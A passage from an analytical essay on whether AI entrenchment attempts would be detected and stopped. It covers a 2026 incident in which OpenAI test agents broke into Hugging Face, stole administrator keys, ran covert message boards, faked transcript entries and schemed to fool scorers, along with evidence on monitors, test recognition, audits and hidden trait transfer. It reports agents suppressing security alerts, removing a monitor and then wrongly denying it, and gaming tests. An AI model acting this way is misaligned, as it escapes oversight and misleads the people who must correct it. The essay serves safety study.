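The figure of 46 days for the first message board is generous to OpenAI. The staff on call understood what the board was on 27 June, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were still unaware of it in early July. The rebuild erased the board only by luck, as a side effect of dealing with the administrator accounts. The second board lasted twelve days.

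Hugging Face responded before it fully understood the intrusion, since a company can lock out an intruder without knowing who it is. But Hugging Face couldn't stop the agents at their source, OpenAI, where they stayed active for another six days.

OpenAI's last response was much faster than its earlier ones. On 19 July, staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including passwords belonging to the company's security monitoring tool. They also took control of a machine that the secrets store ran on and created another administrator account.

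Even so, OpenAI detected the footholds early enough to remove them with disruption it would accept. It began rebuilding the affected systems, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model. Four days later it found one more version of the model and shut that down too. Nobody can undo the copying of Hugging Face's data, but the copying did not make the agents harder to remove.

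### What outlasted the clean-up

The rebuild on 6 July replaced the store but not the model, so it could not remove habits the model had learned in training. The agents that set up the second message board came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board was running. OpenAI later found that agents had sometimes learned in training to communicate through improvised channels, and that training had reinforced this. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised messages hardly changed, but the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data that other agents weren't supposed to have, rose sharply. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers said that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

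Agents soon gained footholds in the rebuilt store too. On 9 July they obtained passes to it that were valid for a year, but failed to turn these into administrator rights. On 13 July they stole the key that the store used to approve administrator passes, which let them make new passes at any time. They left the key, and what they needed to use it, in a part of the store that any agent could read.

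On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found this material and regained administrator access. OpenAI notes that agents that can make new passes don't need to keep anything hidden in the system. Someone checking the list of administrators would have found no sign of the stolen key until an agent used it.

The earlier agents seem just to have left the key lying around, and there is no evidence that they meant it for a successor. But without any arrangement between them, a different model continued from where the first had stopped. This suggests that q, the chance of a successor with the same aims, could be fairly high even for an AI that has done nothing to raise it. However, both models were working on the same test, so they had much the same aim to begin with.

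Other handovers were deliberate. Wijk and colleagues describe an agent with little budget left that passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and far more budget. The new agent went on to coordinate work by hundreds of agents. Some agents also saved notes on the message board so they wouldn't lose them when their sandboxes reset.

Early on 20 July, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts created by models, shut down six programs models had started and disabled 311 sections of the store that agents had used for messages. The old store had been offline for two weeks, so agents had probably created most of the 22 accounts since the rebuild. A daily comparison between the store's administrators and the people who were supposed to have that role might have exposed the first two accounts on 27 June instead of 5 July, and would probably have caught some of the 22.

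### False entries in the record

Many agents wanted to change the record of what they had done. They had worked out within hours how to produce the answers that ExploitGym required, but they believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail them for cheating. They spent days working on ways to deceive it, although OpenAI had no such check in place and they could have got full marks by handing in the answers.

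OpenAI says it saw attempts to manipulate the record of an agent's actions, but that none affected the logs its graders or monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7% of those they studied. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have printed "SPOOFTEST".

These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Wijk and colleagues found no case of an agent changing a transcript afterwards, but agents had found a way to insert a false result while the system was recording the transcript. OpenAI may regard the log as intact because it accurately recorded what it received, but the log would still mislead anyone who relied on it. All the false entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the steps an agent took to set up the insertion stayed visible in its transcript.

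The investigators could not rule out more serious tampering. Some sandbox resets wiped recent parts of a transcript, so an agent that triggered one could have destroyed the evidence. Agents had also gained much deeper access to OpenAI's systems by 19 July, the day before OpenAI made the copy of the message board that the investigators used.

The agents mostly did not tamper with their chains of thought, and they wrote very openly there about their aims. Anyone reading them could easily have spotted the deception. OpenAI monitored the reasoning of some of its models, but it had concentrated on agents that wrote code for its own staff rather than on research tests like these.

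The agents rarely seemed to try to deceive people, as opposed to scorers and automatic security checks. One of the clearest exceptions was an agent that submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and described it as temporary diagnostics. Another agent considered hiding a method from the others, apparently because heavy use might lead someone to fix the weakness it relied on. This is close to entrenchment because the aim would have been to keep access for longer.

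A search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered warning people, but none that tried. This gives a company little reason to hope that its loyal AIs will report disloyal ones.

### Gaps in the independent investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published. OpenAI also chose the dates they would cover, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they read came from 7 July or later. They didn't examine how well OpenAI had detected and responded to the incident, or what agents did on 19 July. The delays in the table and the story of the stolen key therefore depend mostly on OpenAI's account.

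The investigators read the transcripts with the help of AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. When the model wrote up the malicious change to Hugging Face's code, it did not make clear that the agent that made the change had been deceptive. When a second copy was asked to look again, it wrote that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying. The investigators found no instance of the model lying to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

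The choice of transcripts matters most for judging whether patient AIs would be detected. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and most of the transcripts it supplied came from a search for agents that had used the main message board. An agent that stayed off the board would probably not have been in the sample. OpenAI has since reviewed millions of runs, but it improved those searches using what it had learned from the incident, so they may be worse at finding unfamiliar behavior.

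### Older traces found in September

OpenAI's published timeline was incomplete. In September, the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller discovered that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts as early as 13 May, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. The agents had used the accounts to send oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers, apparently to look for weaknesses. There was no evidence that they got in.

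OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the event of 13 May. Its technical report mentions an agent using an exposed password to look for a file that day, but the researchers said the probing went further. The probing began 59 days before the break-in, and the outside researcher found it about four months after it happened. Wiedermann-Moeller thinks catching it in May could have prevented the July attack.

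In another case from May, the gap between noticing an attack and understanding it was even larger. On 11 May agents began flooding RubyGems, a site that distributes software written in the Ruby programming language, with malicious packages. By the next day its security team had noticed and suspended new sign-ups. But nobody publicly connected the attack to OpenAI until 11 September, 123 days after it began, when *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) set out the evidence.

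The agents did little to disguise themselves. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their name or listed as their author, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used the site and said they did so to reach the internet for harmless tasks.

Willison (2026) suggested that the delay occurred either because OpenAI still couldn't find the attack in its own logs after the summer's other incidents, or because it knew and chose not to tell RubyGems. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's staff had not realised the attack had happened until the outside investigators published their report. If so, the company had records of what its agents did but hadn't managed to search them well enough, even after the earlier incidents had given it reason to look.

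### A warning one day earlier

OpenAI says the chain-of-thought monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote so openly about their plans. But OpenAI made this judgement after it knew what had happened, and it gives no false alarm rate for the new monitoring. A monitor that also raised hundreds of false alarms that day might have been much less useful.

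A day would have been enough if staff had acted as they did on 19 July, when they began stopping the tests within six hours. But after an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, they let the run continue, and a day's notice would not have helped if they had done the same again. OpenAI has since told staff to pause any activity they can't quickly show to be harmless. The new monitoring is likely to be much less useful without that rule.

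### How the three views fare

The agents were careless, as people who expect early attempts to give themselves away would predict. They wrote out their plans in plain language and crashed the server they depended on. They were also expert at breaking into software but badly mistaken about how OpenAI would score them. titotal imagines an AI with similarly uneven abilities, excellent at mathematics but hopeless at geopolitics.

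How people responded gives the hopeful view less support. OpenAI's staff or software picked up signs of the agents' activity around 26 May and again on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, but only the last led the company to shut the tests down permanently. The discovery on 5 July also depended on the outage. Agents that sent fewer messages might have kept their accounts for much longer, and a more capable group would probably avoid overloading a server it needed.

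The case is weaker evidence about whether a capable AI would wait. These agents were trying to pass a test, and many had tasks that were probably impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Neither OpenAI nor the investigators describe any plan that went beyond the tests. But GPT-5.6 Sol analysed 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak and classed 66 as having a broader interest in shared infrastructure or passwords. Either would be useful for almost any goal. The investigators didn't have time to check those classifications carefully.

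The agents could sometimes hold back together, but not for long. Early on 13 July they had an attack on the package store ready but waited for a signal from another agent, and used it less than six hours later. At other times agents ignored requests to hold, and one gave the rest only about forty seconds to object to its plan. Waiting for years would take far more discipline, but the agents had invented these rules about waiting and objecting themselves, within a few days of finding one another.

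Gradual entrenchment needn't involve breaking any rules, and these agents broke many, so most of the case is not a good example of it. The way they learned to communicate is a better example. OpenAI unintentionally rewarded the habit, which grew over many training tasks without anyone deciding to allow it. The number of unauthorised messages stayed nearly flat while the serious cases multiplied, so counting messages alone would not have revealed the increase.

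OpenAI ran these tests without the safeguards it uses for customers. In preliminary experiments after the incident, giving agents the instructions and software from its coding product cut their attempts to break into infrastructure to less than 1% of the previous rate. Its automatic reviewer would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs tested. The case is therefore poor evidence of how often customers' agents do such things, but better evidence about agents working inside an AI company, where Shlegeris thinks the more important rogue deployments would probably occur. OpenAI doesn't describe any agent copying the model itself, but these agents held administrator rights inside the company for nine days while their developer kept running the test.

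## Whether monitoring and audits can keep up with more capable AI

OpenAI's agents mostly wrote out their plans in plain language, so a monitor that read their reasoning could have caught them. A more capable model might plan without writing everything down, or behave differently when it thinks somebody is watching. But monitors are AI models too, so whether people detect entrenchment in time depends partly on whether monitors improve faster than other models' ability to evade them. In 2026, developers and outside testers measured some of the progress on both sides.

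### Forty simulated attacks

Anthropic uses AI models to review much of what its agents do inside the company. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, Anthropic tested this monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only 8 every time. Axios does not say what the attacks were.

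The other 12 attacks must have been caught between one and nine times each, so the monitoring caught between 23% and 47% of the 40 attacks in an average trial. If the misses were due to chance, most of the attacks would have been caught at least once in ten trials. A monitor with a 23% chance of catching each attack would miss only about three of the 40 in all ten trials. Missing 20 suggests that the monitoring has gaps, and that running it again on the same attack does little good.

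Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives much higher figures for the monitor the company was then using on coding agents. The monitor caught 91% of 187 simulated subtle attacks, all 37 attacks in one set from outside the company, and 98% of the 46 in another. It also caught all five attacks that people had written into records of real work, though nobody had adjusted those five to get past a monitor.

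Catch rates differ this much because they depend heavily on how hard the attacker tries. A staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, attacked Anthropic's monitoring and concluded that it would very likely catch a highly misaligned model at least once within days or weeks, but would miss some of its attacks (METR, 2026).

Anthropic's monitoring has improved. Its April report on Claude Mythos Preview compared an early monitor with a later one that reasons before it gives a verdict. On 69 tasks in which Mythos Preview had achieved a hidden objective, the early monitor caught 70% and the later one caught 93%. Part of this gain came from flagging more work overall, as the share of ordinary internal work flagged also rose from 0.3% to 1%. Assuming that suspicion scores for innocent and harmful work follow bell curves of equal width, the early monitor would have caught about 83%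 if it had also flagged 1% of ordinary work. Better judgement would account for the remaining ten percentage points. However, the best attack a human tester had devised still got past both monitors almost every time.

A monitor also has to read the right records. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that by the summer, Anthropic's main monitor read 25% of the consequential actions that common coding agents took, but only 0.2% of most other internal work in which models used tools. At 25%, the monitor has a 76% chance of reading at least one step of a five-step attempt, while at 0.2% it has only about a 10% chance of reading at least one step of a fifty-step attempt. Reading one late step can be enough to detect the attempt, because the monitor also reads what led up to it.

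### Why METR thought the risk was low

In the August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". METR examined that estimate in October, in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and its best guess was that Anthropic was right. But METR attributed the low risk mainly to the limits of the models' abilities, rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

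METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi summarized that METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk is low.

METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led it to think that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. By contrast, in its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. The October review shows that a developer's published evidence can make its monitoring look better than it is, even when the developer is unusually open about its failures.

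Models' limited ability is reassuring only while it lasts. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* says the earlier exercise found that models could already start small rogue deployments at all four companies, but that the tester at Anthropic found them "comically bad" at key parts of the process.

Anthropic's own argument still depends on its models being bad at hiding things. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi thinks this is probably true for now, but notes that Anthropic admits many of its other claims would fail if it were false. The evidence for it also comes largely from tests, and a model that was very good at hiding things might hide that ability from the tests.

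### Did the models hide what they did?

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used passwords leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

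Anthropic found no attempt by any of the models to conceal evidence, but it did find what it calls biased reasoning. Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't. To test how much this belief mattered, Anthropic restarted the model from points partway through the incident and edited what it saw. When the surroundings looked more real, the model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions didn't meaningfully change, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

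When other copies of Mythos 5 were shown the same evidence one piece at a time and without the history, they were much more likely to recognise that it came from a real system. The model could interpret the evidence correctly, but it tended not to when doing so would have meant giving up on the task.

Anthropic then gave the records to its new offline monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the event and look for sabotage or extreme recklessness. They caught the other incidents they were tested on but missed the one involving Mythos 5. The model hadn't hidden anything, but its reasoning persuaded the monitors that the situation wasn't real. *SHADE-Arena*, a test of whether agents can carry out secret sabotage alongside ordinary work, had already found that AI monitors often notice things people would miss in a long record, but can believe a clearly false story that justifies an attack.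 Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the Mythos 5 behaviour reliably.

In August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a case with more obvious deception. It had deliberately given models internet access and run one exercise 122 times in late July. According to rud.is, the models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real targets across ten of the runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

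In the most serious case, an agent offered an open-source project a real bug fix with malicious code hidden inside, and used a second account to fake approval of the change. CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly* (2026) describes a model creating fake identities and trying to persuade real people to accept malicious code. The agent deceived outsiders, but this doesn't establish that it was hiding anything from its testers. Anthropic's September assessment did not cover the case.

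OpenAI's disclosure of 20 October describes the incidents that come closest to an attack on monitoring itself. The Indian Express reports that on 3 October an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol treated an instruction not to send Slack messages as covering safety notifications too, and suppressed all automatic security alerts. Three days later an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed a safety monitor while copying some code, then wrongly reported that it hadn't.

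| Incident | Deception of outsiders | Hiding from the developer or tester |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's four break-ins | Malicious package in a public repository | None found |
| UK tests, July | Hidden code and a false approval | Not established |
| OpenAI, 3 October | None reported | Suppressed security alerts |
| OpenAI, 6 October | None reported | Removed a monitor, then wrongly denied it |

The wrong denial could have been a lie or a mistake. OpenAI says both agents considered whether to preserve the monitoring, then read routine coding instructions as permission to weaken it. The company had no satisfying explanation yet and was testing whether its models tend to look for reasons to avoid being monitored.

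The October agents and Mythos 5 each came up with an excuse for what they were doing and wrote it down. This is better for detection than silence, because a sceptical reader can find the excuse and reject it, but it misleads any monitor that accepts a model's description of its own situation. Removing a monitor can also matter long after the task is over, since later agents may go unwatched too.

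### Reasoning that people can read

Many of these investigations relied on reading models' chains of thought. This could stop working if a model plans without writing its plans down, or writes something misleading while it plans.

Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model gives a full and accurate account of its reasoning, since studies have found many cases of models leaving out unflattering information. It makes the weaker claim that Mythos Preview can't do long, step-by-step reasoning about something without writing about it legibly. One test of this replaced the model's written reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. If the model had been storing hidden information in its exact wording, the paraphrase should have destroyed that information and made the answers worse, but the answers were just as good.

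SHADE-Arena is also the main test of misleading reasoning, since a model succeeds only if it completes the secret task without a monitor noticing. When models reasoned at length, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier Claude models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview.

This is still a low rate. If attempts were independent, a model would need about 18 of them for an even chance of at least one undetected success, and the monitor could catch it on any of the others. A model that could choose when to make an attempt would do much better. When testers told Mythos Preview to attempt a secret task only if it was confident, it tried only one of the SHADE-Arena tasks and succeeded undetected about 35% of the time. But the same instruction made it do worse on a second test, so Anthropic thinks the first result may have been a coincidence.

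The test may also understate how well a model could hide an aim of its own. The testers put the secret task in the model's instructions, so the model can easily mention it in its reasoning. An aim learned in training might be easier for the model to keep out of its reasoning.

Training can make chains of thought less reliable. If a model earns more reward when its reasoning looks good, it may learn to write good-looking reasoning while behaving as badly as before. Developers therefore try not to reward or punish the reasoning itself. Anthropic found that a technical error had exposed reasoning to the software that calculates rewards in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, the practice tasks used to train it. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know how much difference the error made, but thinks it may have improved Mythos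 Preview's ability to keep secrets.

Another Anthropic experiment suggests why feedback of this kind is dangerous. Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to rewrite records of cheating so that the training monitor would be less likely to flag them. With one attempt and no feedback, the model never got a type of cheating below the level at which Anthropic would treat it as a severe problem. With up to fifty attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning, it succeeded with about 40% of the types. A monitor that works well against a model that knows little about it may therefore fail once the model has practiced against it.

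Developers can control how much practice a model gets. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April and added safeguards against accidentally training on reasoning. Every developer would have to keep taking such precautions as its training systems changed, and Anthropic made this error even though it had been trying to avoid it.

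### Recognising a test

A model that can detect tests can behave well in them and badly elsewhere. Suppose it never misbehaves when it detects a test, but misbehaves in 5% of all other situations. A hundred tests would have a 99% chance of exposing it if it detected none of them, but only a 40% chance if it detected ninety. Running a thousand tests would bring the chance back to 99%, but only if at least a hundred went undetected.

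According to Anthropic's August report, as described in Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, models may recognise tests more consistently and understand how they are monitored better than researchers believe. A model could also do badly on purpose, for instance to improve its chances of being released or to attract less monitoring.

Researchers can use a model's internal activity to check whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic found patterns of internal activity related to recognising a test, suppressed them, and repeated many of its behavioural tests. The model became modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions and to help with misuse, but deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. This is some evidence that the model was not hiding such aims only in tests, though Anthropic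 had no direct evidence that the method would reveal a model that was.

The break-ins show how hard the question is to settle. In Anthropic's simulation of a misconfigured test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. In a simulated replay of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. In a real system they might have behaved better, or they might have called it simulated too, as Mythos 5 did.

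When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about the incident, the model was more willing to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answer. This shows that what the model said depended on who it thought would see it, though it doesn't show that the model had a plan.

Watching a model do real work is the best way to check whether its behaviour in tests is typical, because there is no test for it to recognise. Anthropic says it saw the most worrying behaviour from early versions of Mythos Preview during use inside the company, rather than in its planned evaluations. But this kind of check finds problems only after the model has started work, when an AI that wanted to entrench itself would already have access to real accounts and computing time.

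### Audits that look for planted aims

Nobody knows which released models have hidden aims, so researchers test audits by deliberately training hidden aims into models. One group trains a model to misbehave in a particular way, and another tries to find out what is wrong with it. Anthropic had run four major exercises of this kind by April 2026, and its audits detected the misaligned models in the first three but not in the fourth.

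Several kinds of audit have found problems that researchers deliberately planted in models. In one, people worked out what was wrong with a small model that had been trained to be subtly misaligned. In another, an automated auditor working without human help identified 7 of 10 odd behaviours that researchers had given models through the models' instructions. A later exercise mixed three models trained to undermine Anthropic with two harmless ones. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three and flagged neither of the harmless models.

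These samples are small. An audit with only a 60% chance of finding a hidden aim would still have a better than one-in-five chance of finding all three. The three models had also not been trained to conceal their behaviour. Only one of the major exercises involved extensive work by researchers to make the bad trait hard to discover.

In the exercise that failed, the model put flaws into code only in circumstances that tend to arise after it has been in use for a while. The audit did not reproduce those circumstances, so the model behaved normally throughout. But Anthropic's monitoring caught the harmful behaviour when it occurred, and the tools that monitor training flagged the data that had produced the behaviour.

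The safeguards did not all fail together, which is encouraging for anyone relying on several of them. If an AI waits before misbehaving, though, the audit would be the most important safeguard, because monitoring would have no bad behaviour to detect yet.

Anthropic distinguishes coherent misalignment, in which a model pursues one bad aim across most situations, from misalignment that depends on context. It considers the coherent kind more dangerous and thinks audits are better at finding it. That seems right for now, but a coherent and careful model might deliberately act on its aim only in rare circumstances, and would then look much like a model whose misalignment depends on context.

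### Traits passed through training data

An entrenchment attempt is hardest to detect in a model's successor, because a trait might pass to it through data that looks harmless. The clearest evidence comes from *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025). The experimenters made a model prefer owls and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered the lists so that they contained only numbers, then trained a second model on them. The second model also came to prefer owls.

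The effect mostly disappeared when the two models did not start from the same underlying model. A developer therefore has some protection if it trains a successor from scratch, but much less if it keeps adjusting the same model. The experimenters also chose the trait themselves, and the experiment does not show a model deliberately passing on an aim.

Developers train models on the output of earlier ones. Anthropic, for example, used examples from previous Claude models to start off Mythos Preview's reasoning. It also lists possible causes of misalignment that monitoring of training might not detect, including data that looks harmless item by item but teaches something bad in total. It expects problems of this kind to be less severe, because it sees no reason for them to add up to a consistent, strategic aim.

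The chance that a successor shares an AI's aims, q, could also be high for this reason, even if the AI did nothing that left a trace.

An AI that deliberately tried to influence its successor would be easier to catch than one that did so unintentionally. In simulations run by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, agents mislabelled transcripts to shape what happened afterwards. A developer can have people or an unrelated model relabel some of the transcripts and look for differences that favour one outcome. Rechecking labels would not reveal a liking for owls passed on through a list of numbers, so developers also have to test the successor's behaviour.

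### What defenders gain

More capable models are better at monitoring. In *Monitoring benchmark/Semi-automated red-teaming for AI control*, Claude Opus 4.5 caught 71% of the attacks in a hard set, GPT-5 caught 11%, and a much smaller model caught none. A developer can use its newest model as a monitor as soon as that model is ready, so the monitor needn't be weaker than the agent it monitors.

A monitor that runs on the same model as the agent may share the agent's blind spots or be convinced by the same excuses. It might also deliberately hide misconduct by another copy of itself. Anthropic looked for this in small tests of Mythos Preview and saw nothing concerning, but said the situations were probably not very realistic. A developer could avoid some of these problems by adding a second monitor built on another company's model.

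Defenders also keep the records, so they can search them for past incidents. After finding the fourth break-in, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as serious.

Even so, Anthropic didn't find the fourth incident, which dated from January, until August. An earlier scan of 141,000 transcripts had missed it because the scan overlooked a set that also had internet access. thezvi objects to the claim that monitoring would reveal a badly misaligned model, arguing that nobody at Anthropic noticed any of the break-ins until OpenAI's case prompted them to look.

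Old logs become more useful as monitors improve. If today's monitor misses an attempt, and each new generation of monitors has an independent 30% chance of finding it in the logs, the chance that at least one of the next three generations finds it is 66%. An AI that wants to stay hidden therefore has to fool future monitors, which it cannot practise against.

Anthropic has already had to review old records in this way. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, for eleven months, the company ran contractors' conversations without the software that blocks dangerous biology requests. The setting that turned the software off also stopped Anthropic from recording which conversations the software would have flagged. But the company had kept transcripts, and when a newer model reviewed them, it flagged 62 conversations that were not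 deliberate tests. According to rud.is, Anthropic found no evidence of worrying misuse in those 62.

Developers can rerun a model's decisions as well as read its transcripts. One of the models in the four break-ins stopped its attack when it identified its target as real, which looked like good judgement. When Anthropic restarted the model from earlier points, it continued the attack in most of the reruns. The original outcome may have been luck, which reading the transcript would not have revealed.

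A search of old logs may find an entrenchment attempt too late to reverse it. Live monitoring is therefore more useful when an attempt is fast, though log searches are more useful against slow ones. Since the summer, Anthropic has added a live monitor to its test environments that can block an attempted escape, end the task and alert a person.

Monitoring and audits both need a record to work from. In one case in the August report, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive group of computers, and nobody was logging the employee's use of AI. The agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. According to rud.is, Anthropic found out only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete its own jobs and made a mistake, but it has no monitoring record that could confirm this.

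## Whether a detected attempt would be recognised and stopped

Even a good monitor only produces an alert, and someone then has to decide what it means and whether to stop anything. Better detection alone would not have helped OpenAI's staff, who worked out much of what was behind the alert of 27 June and still let the test continue.

### Three harmless explanations

People who receive an alert can usually think of a harmless explanation, and it is often right. The simplest is a bug, since an agent that floods a server may be stuck in a loop. OpenAI says its agents' behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take specialists from several teams. An engineer on call at night may know only one of those categories.

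Another explanation is that the test itself produced the behaviour. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on AI "scheming" with earlier attempts to teach language to apes. Those attempts caused great excitement but failed, partly because researchers were biased and never settled what would count as evidence. The paper doesn't dismiss the idea that AIs may scheme, but it urges researchers to rely less on anecdotes and to use proper control conditions. This is good advice for a study, but an operator responding to a live alert doesn't have time for a controlled experiment.

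The third explanation is cheating. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names attempts to look up answers as a main cause of the July break-in, and compares them to a game-playing program that kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing a boat race. That is probably right about how the break-in began, but calling all of it cheating makes it sound more familiar than it was. OpenAI also found that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting access and passwords for the whole group.

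Depending on which explanation they accept, engineers patch a bug, rewrite a bad test, or change the rewards that encouraged cheating. None of these repairs would reliably remove a hidden aim, but if the misbehaviour happened to stop afterwards, staff would probably conclude that they had found the cause.

People can pause an AI before they know which explanation is right. Suppose a day's pause costs a company $200,000, and a real attempt left running for that day would do $20 million of damage on average. Pausing is then worthwhile if there is more than a 1% chance that the attempt is real, so an engineer who is 95% sure of a harmless explanation should still pause.

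But much of the damage may fall on others. If the company would bear only $1 million of it, pausing pays for the company only when the chance is above 20%, so the same engineer would let the AI run.

### Caught and still in use

In 2024 Buck Shlegeris argued that a developer might catch its AI trying to escape but keep using it anyway. Shlegeris imagined a company whose AIs do most of its research. One of them makes a determined attempt to escape, and some staff want to shut it down. Their colleagues reply that the model was trained on many stories about AIs escaping and may just have been imitating them. Nobody can prove them wrong, the model is very valuable and competitors are close behind, so the company keeps running it.

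Shlegeris suggested that an AI trying to escape might have only a 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt, even at a fairly irresponsible company. At that rate, the chance that it has escaped is 18% after 20 attempts and reaches 50% only after 69. The company would therefore have plenty of evidence while it could still act. Shlegeris also doubted that training would remove the behaviour quickly. Others worry that training against each attempt would remove only the obvious attempts, making the problem easier to deny.

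The first evidence that an AI is dangerous may look ambiguous to outsiders, and the company decides how much of it they see. It may therefore not prompt the strong government response that critics expected from clear evidence.

Developers' behaviour since July 2026 provides a partial test.

| What the developer stopped | For how long | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: an internal model that had posted test results online | Temporarily | The model returned to internal use |
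| OpenAI: the research model behind most of the July attack | From 25 July | OpenAI quarantined its weights |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | GPT-6 Astra, from 3 September |
| OpenAI: its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | The run restarted |
| Anthropic: some testing of Claude | Temporarily | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |

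The first of these is closest to Shlegeris's story. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, OpenAI had told the model to keep its results private, but it hacked its way onto the internet and published them. OpenAI withdrew the model, improved its safeguards and redeployed it. An employee took the withdrawal as a good sign, because staff loved the model and losing it slowed their research. The public didn't hear about the incident for at least ten weeks.

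OpenAI gave up the July research model for longer, which counts against Shlegeris's prediction. But it had never planned to release that model, so it lost less by giving it up. It kept using GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a smaller part in the attack.

The two-week pause was a bigger sacrifice. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety concerns. However, the company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to the break-in. Astra, which had no part in the attack, had shown signs of reaching a level of hacking ability at which OpenAI had already promised to pause. So the pause is partly evidence that a developer will pause at a threshold it set in advance. That threshold was based on a model's capabilities, so it would not have caught a less capable model that was trying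 to entrench itself.

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had reached the critical level and judged its safeguards good enough for release. Some cybersecurity customers got access two days later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. That was 45 days after OpenAI had linked the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents.

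OpenAI had some evidence that GPT-6 Astra was better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests built from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did. Astra also never tried to get around an automatic reviewer that had blocked it. Even so, an agent running on Astra removed a safety monitor in October. The tests didn't cover that exact situation, but they had made Astra seem more likely to respect safeguards than it was.

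Anthropic had been more reluctant than OpenAI to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that, days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic insisted its safety measures were solid enough to continue. By the end of August, Anthropic was calling for companies to coordinate on the pace of development. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 with lower costs* links to a report that Anthropic had resumed testing Claude with stronger safeguards after the break-ins. The article adds that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to ignore constraints, but more likely to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify.

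The releases continued, and in November 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied on its capabilities index.

Developers do pause after a serious incident, but mostly for weeks, and they tend to repair and bring back the models they value. None of them had concluded that a model was trying to escape for its own reasons, so nobody knows how they would respond if they did.

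### Thirty minutes to rule out a real attempt

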